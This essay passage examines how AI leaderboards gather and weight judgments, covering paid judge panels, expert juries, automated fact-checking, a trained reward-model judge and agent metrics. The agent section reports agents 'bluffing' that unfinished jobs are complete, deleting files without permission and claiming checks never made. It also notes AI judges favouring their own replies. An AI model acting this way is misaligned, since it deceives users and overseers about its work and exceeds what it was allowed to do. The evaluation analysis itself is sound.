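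Wu and Aji's paid judges had to wait 20 seconds before voting and still missed many errors. Few volunteers would wait that long. A shorter wait might discourage the most careless clicks, but it doesn't make anyone check the facts.

Judges in Social Arena had a much more demanding task. In one scene, two former colleagues meet in a café, one now running a successful company and the other afraid of losing their job. Two anonymous models each wrote the next line for the same character and explained what the people in the scene felt and wanted. At least three judges compared the lines and explanations, and the majority decided.

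Wang and colleagues gave the judges detailed criteria. A response that wrongly inferred someone's feelings lost, however good the rest of its analysis was, and an invented detail counted as an error. Judges had to give specific reasons for every choice, and "clearer" or "more thorough" was not enough. Experts then checked a sample of each judge's work. If less than 75% of the sample passed, Wang and colleagues discarded that judge's whole batch and retrained the judge.

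All three judges agreed in 39% of cases, and each gave a different verdict in 8%. If they had guessed at random among the four possible verdicts, those figures would have been 6% and 38%. The longer answer won 51.05% of comparisons, so the judges showed almost no preference for longer answers.

That result doesn't prove that written reasons remove the bias. The models had to keep their dialogue to one to three sentences, which left little room for padding or decorative formatting. Wang and colleagues list the short answers as one explanation, along with the criteria and the required reasons. To separate these effects, they would need to show the same pairs of long answers to two groups of judges and ask only one group for reasons. Arena could run that test on a random sample of its battles.

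Recruiting and training the judges cost $132,400 for 17,676 votes, or about $7.50 a vote. With three judges, each battle costs about $22.50. Every battle provides a result for two models, so giving 20 models 1,000 battles each would take 10,000 battles and cost about $225,000. A company with Arena's revenue could afford that, though Arena's longer replies would take more time to judge. At $7.50 each, Arena's 82 million votes would have cost more than $600 million. Written reasons are therefore practical for a panel that checks the leading models, but not for the whole crowd.

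Judges' explanations also give developers better training data. Sacra's *Turning Judgments Into Training Data* points out that an explained judgment shows a developer what went wrong as well as which reply lost. Wang and colleagues extracted 51,203 separate assessments from their judges' comments and grouped them into 100 criteria. A developer could use that list to make its model better at settling disagreements, or to teach it the phrases that judges associate with empathy.

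### Paying a panel

Publicity can change who votes on an open leaderboard. If the organiser instead chooses and pays a panel of voters, a developer can't fill it with fans by publicising a launch, and anyone trying to rig the vote would have to find and bribe panel members. The members could still vote for answers because they are attractively presented.

HUMAINE recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, balanced across 22 demographic groups, to compare 28 models in ordinary conversations. Petrova and colleagues found that age divided participants more than any other characteristic they examined, and that a model's rank could change substantially from one age group to another. A launch that attracts mostly young voters could therefore change an open leaderboard's ranking even if everyone votes honestly. A balanced panel prevents this, but it isn't a random sample of the public,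 because its members have already signed up for paid studies.

Balance also requires many judgments. Prolific, the company that runs the panel, calls the leaderboard "living data" on its project page, *HUMAINE*, and reports 21,352 judgments on 27 models, with an average of about 1,580 involving each model. If the 22 groups were equal in size and didn't overlap, each would have provided about 72 judgments per model, and the margin of error on a win rate would be about ±12 percentage points. HUMAINE uses a statistical model that shares information between groups, which should reduce that error.

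The panel was much less useful for judging safety. Petrova and colleagues report that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of comparisons on which model was better overall. This may be because everyday conversations seldom give a model a chance to do anything dangerous. Tests designed to provoke unsafe behaviour would probably distinguish the models better than asking more members of the public.

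Expert judgments don't have to cost much more than Social Arena's. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that the recruitment company Mercor charges AI labs $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates to grade models' work. At five minutes a battle, that is $5 to $17 a judgment. Contra Labs already uses professionals for its Human Creativity Benchmark, asking them for a preference, ratings and written reasons. But a panel of lawyers can't rank models for medicine or programming, so a general leaderboard would need several panels.

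### Combining the public with a panel

Eurovision gives juries half the points, and a leaderboard could combine two ratings in the same way. Suppose the public rates model A at 1500 and model B at 1485, while an expert panel rates A at 1460 and B at 1490. If the panel has weight *w*, each model's final score is:

(1 − w) × public rating + w × panel rating

A leads by 15 points with the public and trails by 30 with the panel, so B wins if the panel's weight, *w*, is more than one-third. A wins by about four points if the weight is 25%, and B wins by 7.5 if it is 50%.

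Now suppose 5% of the public recognise A and always choose it, which adds about 17 points to its public rating. Giving the panel and the public equal weight halves that gain to 8.5 points in the final score, but this is still enough for A to beat B by one point. The organiser would have to give the panel about 52% of the weight for B to stay ahead.

A small panel reduces the influence of campaigns but also adds random error. A rating based on 10,000 public votes has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while one based on 500 panel votes has a standard error of about 15.5. Averaging the two equally gives a standard error of about eight.

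The stated weights can also be misleading. Wu and Aji's experts spread their ratings about twice as widely as their crowd did, so in a simple average of the two, the experts would account for about two-thirds of the spread. The organiser would need to put both sets of ratings on a common scale before weighting them.

Since July 2026, Arena has run a ranking that combines human votes with automated fact-checking instead of a panel's judgments. For a random sample of battles, AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each checkable claim is to be true. The reply whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison. Arena adjusts these results so that they vary about as much as human votes, then fits a single set of ratings to both, with a default weight of 25% for factuality.

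The weight matters because the two kinds of result are only weakly related. When Arena gave factuality more weight in July, OpenAI and Grok models rose or held steady, while Claude and Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped sharply. But visitors see the factuality-weighted ranking only if they switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), so developers still have more to gain from the default ranking.

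Fact-checking directly addresses attractive replies that contain errors, which style control handles only indirectly. But if the score is the share of claims that are true, padding can raise it. If one of a reply's five claims is false, 80% of its claims are true. Adding five obvious facts raises that to 90% without correcting the error, and makes the reply longer, which voters often like. Arena could count false claims instead, but that would penalise long, useful replies that contain a single mistake.

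### Replacing voters with a trained judge

On 30 July 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the company introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before enough people have voted on it. AutoEval uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. It works in four steps:

1. Sample prompts and replies from real battles.
2. Have the new model answer the same prompts.
3. Use the reward model to score both replies and turn the difference into a probability that a voter would prefer the new one.
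4. Combine these simulated votes with human votes on the other models to calculate a rating.

This takes less than an hour. Arena labels the scores and updates them once it has enough human votes.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than ten points apart, AutoEval picked the better-rated one over 90% of the time.

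AutoEval stops fans from voting directly for a new model, because the reward model replaces human voters. It protects less against attractive presentation, because the reward model inherits the voters' weaknesses. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles and Arena, add that it is hard to see what criteria such reward models use. They propose instead using preference data to learn written criteria for judging images. Anyone could inspect those criteria, but developers could also use them as a checklist.

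The 0.98 correlation doesn't show how accurate AutoEval would be if developers optimised for it. Many of the tested models came out before AutoEval, so their developers couldn't have optimised for it. A developer can now tune its model against its own reward model, which could inflate the AutoEval score if Arena's reward model makes similar mistakes. Human votes would later correct the inflated score, but perhaps not until after the launch publicity.

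Quick scores could also encourage developers to test more variants. Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before full testing. If developers can do this privately, they could screen 100 variants instead of ten. In the earlier example, the best of 100 would be about 75 points above average, compared with 46 for the best of ten. A limit on variants in live battles would not prevent this screening.

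Using an ordinary chatbot as the judge would create different problems. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than humans did. In a Social Arena test of 152 comparisons, four AI judges matched the expert verdict 43% to 45% of the time, compared with 84% for individual human judges. Those four models are no longer the strongest available, but the gap was large. Arena's reward model predicted votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose AI judges, so it is the better substitute for that purpose.

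### Measuring what agents do

Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models that carry out tasks such as writing software or preparing documents. It assigns models to sessions at random, so a developer can't choose the easiest tasks. Arena started with five measures: whether users approved the result, whether they praised it more than they complained, whether the agent accepted corrections, how quickly it recovered from errors when running commands, and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

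The last two measures depend on what happened in the computer system, so they are harder to influence with a friendly tone. The other three depend on users' reactions. Arena found that agents occasionally presented a job as complete when they had left part of it undone, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may approve the work.

In October, Arena added a separate Alignment Index that measures this kind of deception, along with unauthorised actions and false attribution. It covers 27 models and 90,000 real sessions. The failures include deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that were never made. The index gives developers a reason to fix faults that satisfied users may never see.

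Some of the original measures rewarded the wrong behaviour. In September, Arena changed its score for accepting corrections because a model that made more mistakes had more chances to fix them, while one that was right the first time got no credit. In October, it replaced the error-recovery score, which had ignored sessions without errors and sometimes counted an unrelated command as a recovery. The new score counts failures per command, and an AI judge decides which commands failed. A developer could lower its model's failure rate by training it to run extra commands that always work.

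These measures give developers a target closer to finished work, and they are easier to fix than voters' tastes. Arena could identify the flaw in its correction score and rewrite the definition, but it can't change people's fondness for long replies. Developers may also win more votes by making software that works. In a November experiment, Arena had AI agents use applications and judge how well they functioned, then trained a model with those judgments as its only reward. The training raised the model's score by 50 Arena points.

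### Who runs the leaderboard

Safeguards depend on an organiser willing to enforce them against powerful contestants. Compar:IA began inside the French administration with support from the Ministry of Culture and the government's digital affairs directorate. At first it relied on free computing credits from companies including Google and Microsoft, even though Google's models compete in the ranking. Termignon and colleagues say the site now pays for its own use of models, partly to avoid depending on such donations.

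A government may still want its country's companies to do well. Compar:IA's default settings don't suggest that it favours them, since those settings include the style control that pushed the French model Mistral Medium far down the ranking. The site also publishes its data under an open licence so outsiders can recalculate the ranking, though it leaves out about 5% of conversations to protect privacy. It had collected about 250,000 votes by February 2026, far fewer than Arena. Its team warns against treating the ranking as a formal benchmark.

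Other organisers also have interests in the results. Arena sells evaluations to the laboratories it ranks, and Prolific sells access to the kind of panel that HUMAINE uses. Several of Social Arena's creators work for Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came a close second to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and another Qwen model wrote the scenes. Outside firms recruited the judges, who didn't know which models they were comparing, and a smaller Qwen model finished near the bottom. These facts make deliberate favouritism less likely, but a Qwen model might still do better on scenes written by a related model.

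A commercial leaderboard could also reduce such conflicts without public funding. It could pay an outside auditor to check all its votes, including those it doesn't publish, and let the auditor report problems without the leaderboard's approval. Arena funds independent academic research on evaluation, but that doesn't require anyone to audit its rankings.

### Where the comparison with awards fails

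Because awards have a closing date, the Academy can review a disputed campaign before the final vote. Leaderboards run continuously, and a model's rank may bring in customers and decide bets on the day it appears, before a slow check is finished. But a leaderboard can correct a rating later. It could also hold a regular final round in which a paid panel compares the top ten models, as awards do with their finalists.

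Award voters all judge the same films or songs, whereas Arena's voters bring their own questions. Giving a panel fixed questions would make comparisons fairer and stop people from choosing prompts that suit a favourite, but developers could prepare for those questions once they leaked. The organiser could instead give the panel fresh questions from real users, though panel members would not always know what those users needed.

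The largest difference between awards and model leaderboards is that developers can retrain a model on its judges' past decisions. A studio can learn what Oscar voters like, but it can't automatically remake a finished film to suit them. In October 2026, Arena announced that it had trained an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on five million of its own votes combined with written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's live image-generation leaderboard. The result shows how much past votes can help a contestant, though people may well have liked the new pictures for good reasons.

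Openness is therefore riskier for leaderboards than for awards. Published votes let outsiders check a ranking, but developers can also use them to train models to rank higher. When Compar:IA's team surveyed people who had requested its data, eight of the 25 who replied had used it to train models. Leaderboard operators could give auditors immediate access to a panel's votes and publish them several months later, after replacing the panel's members and questions.
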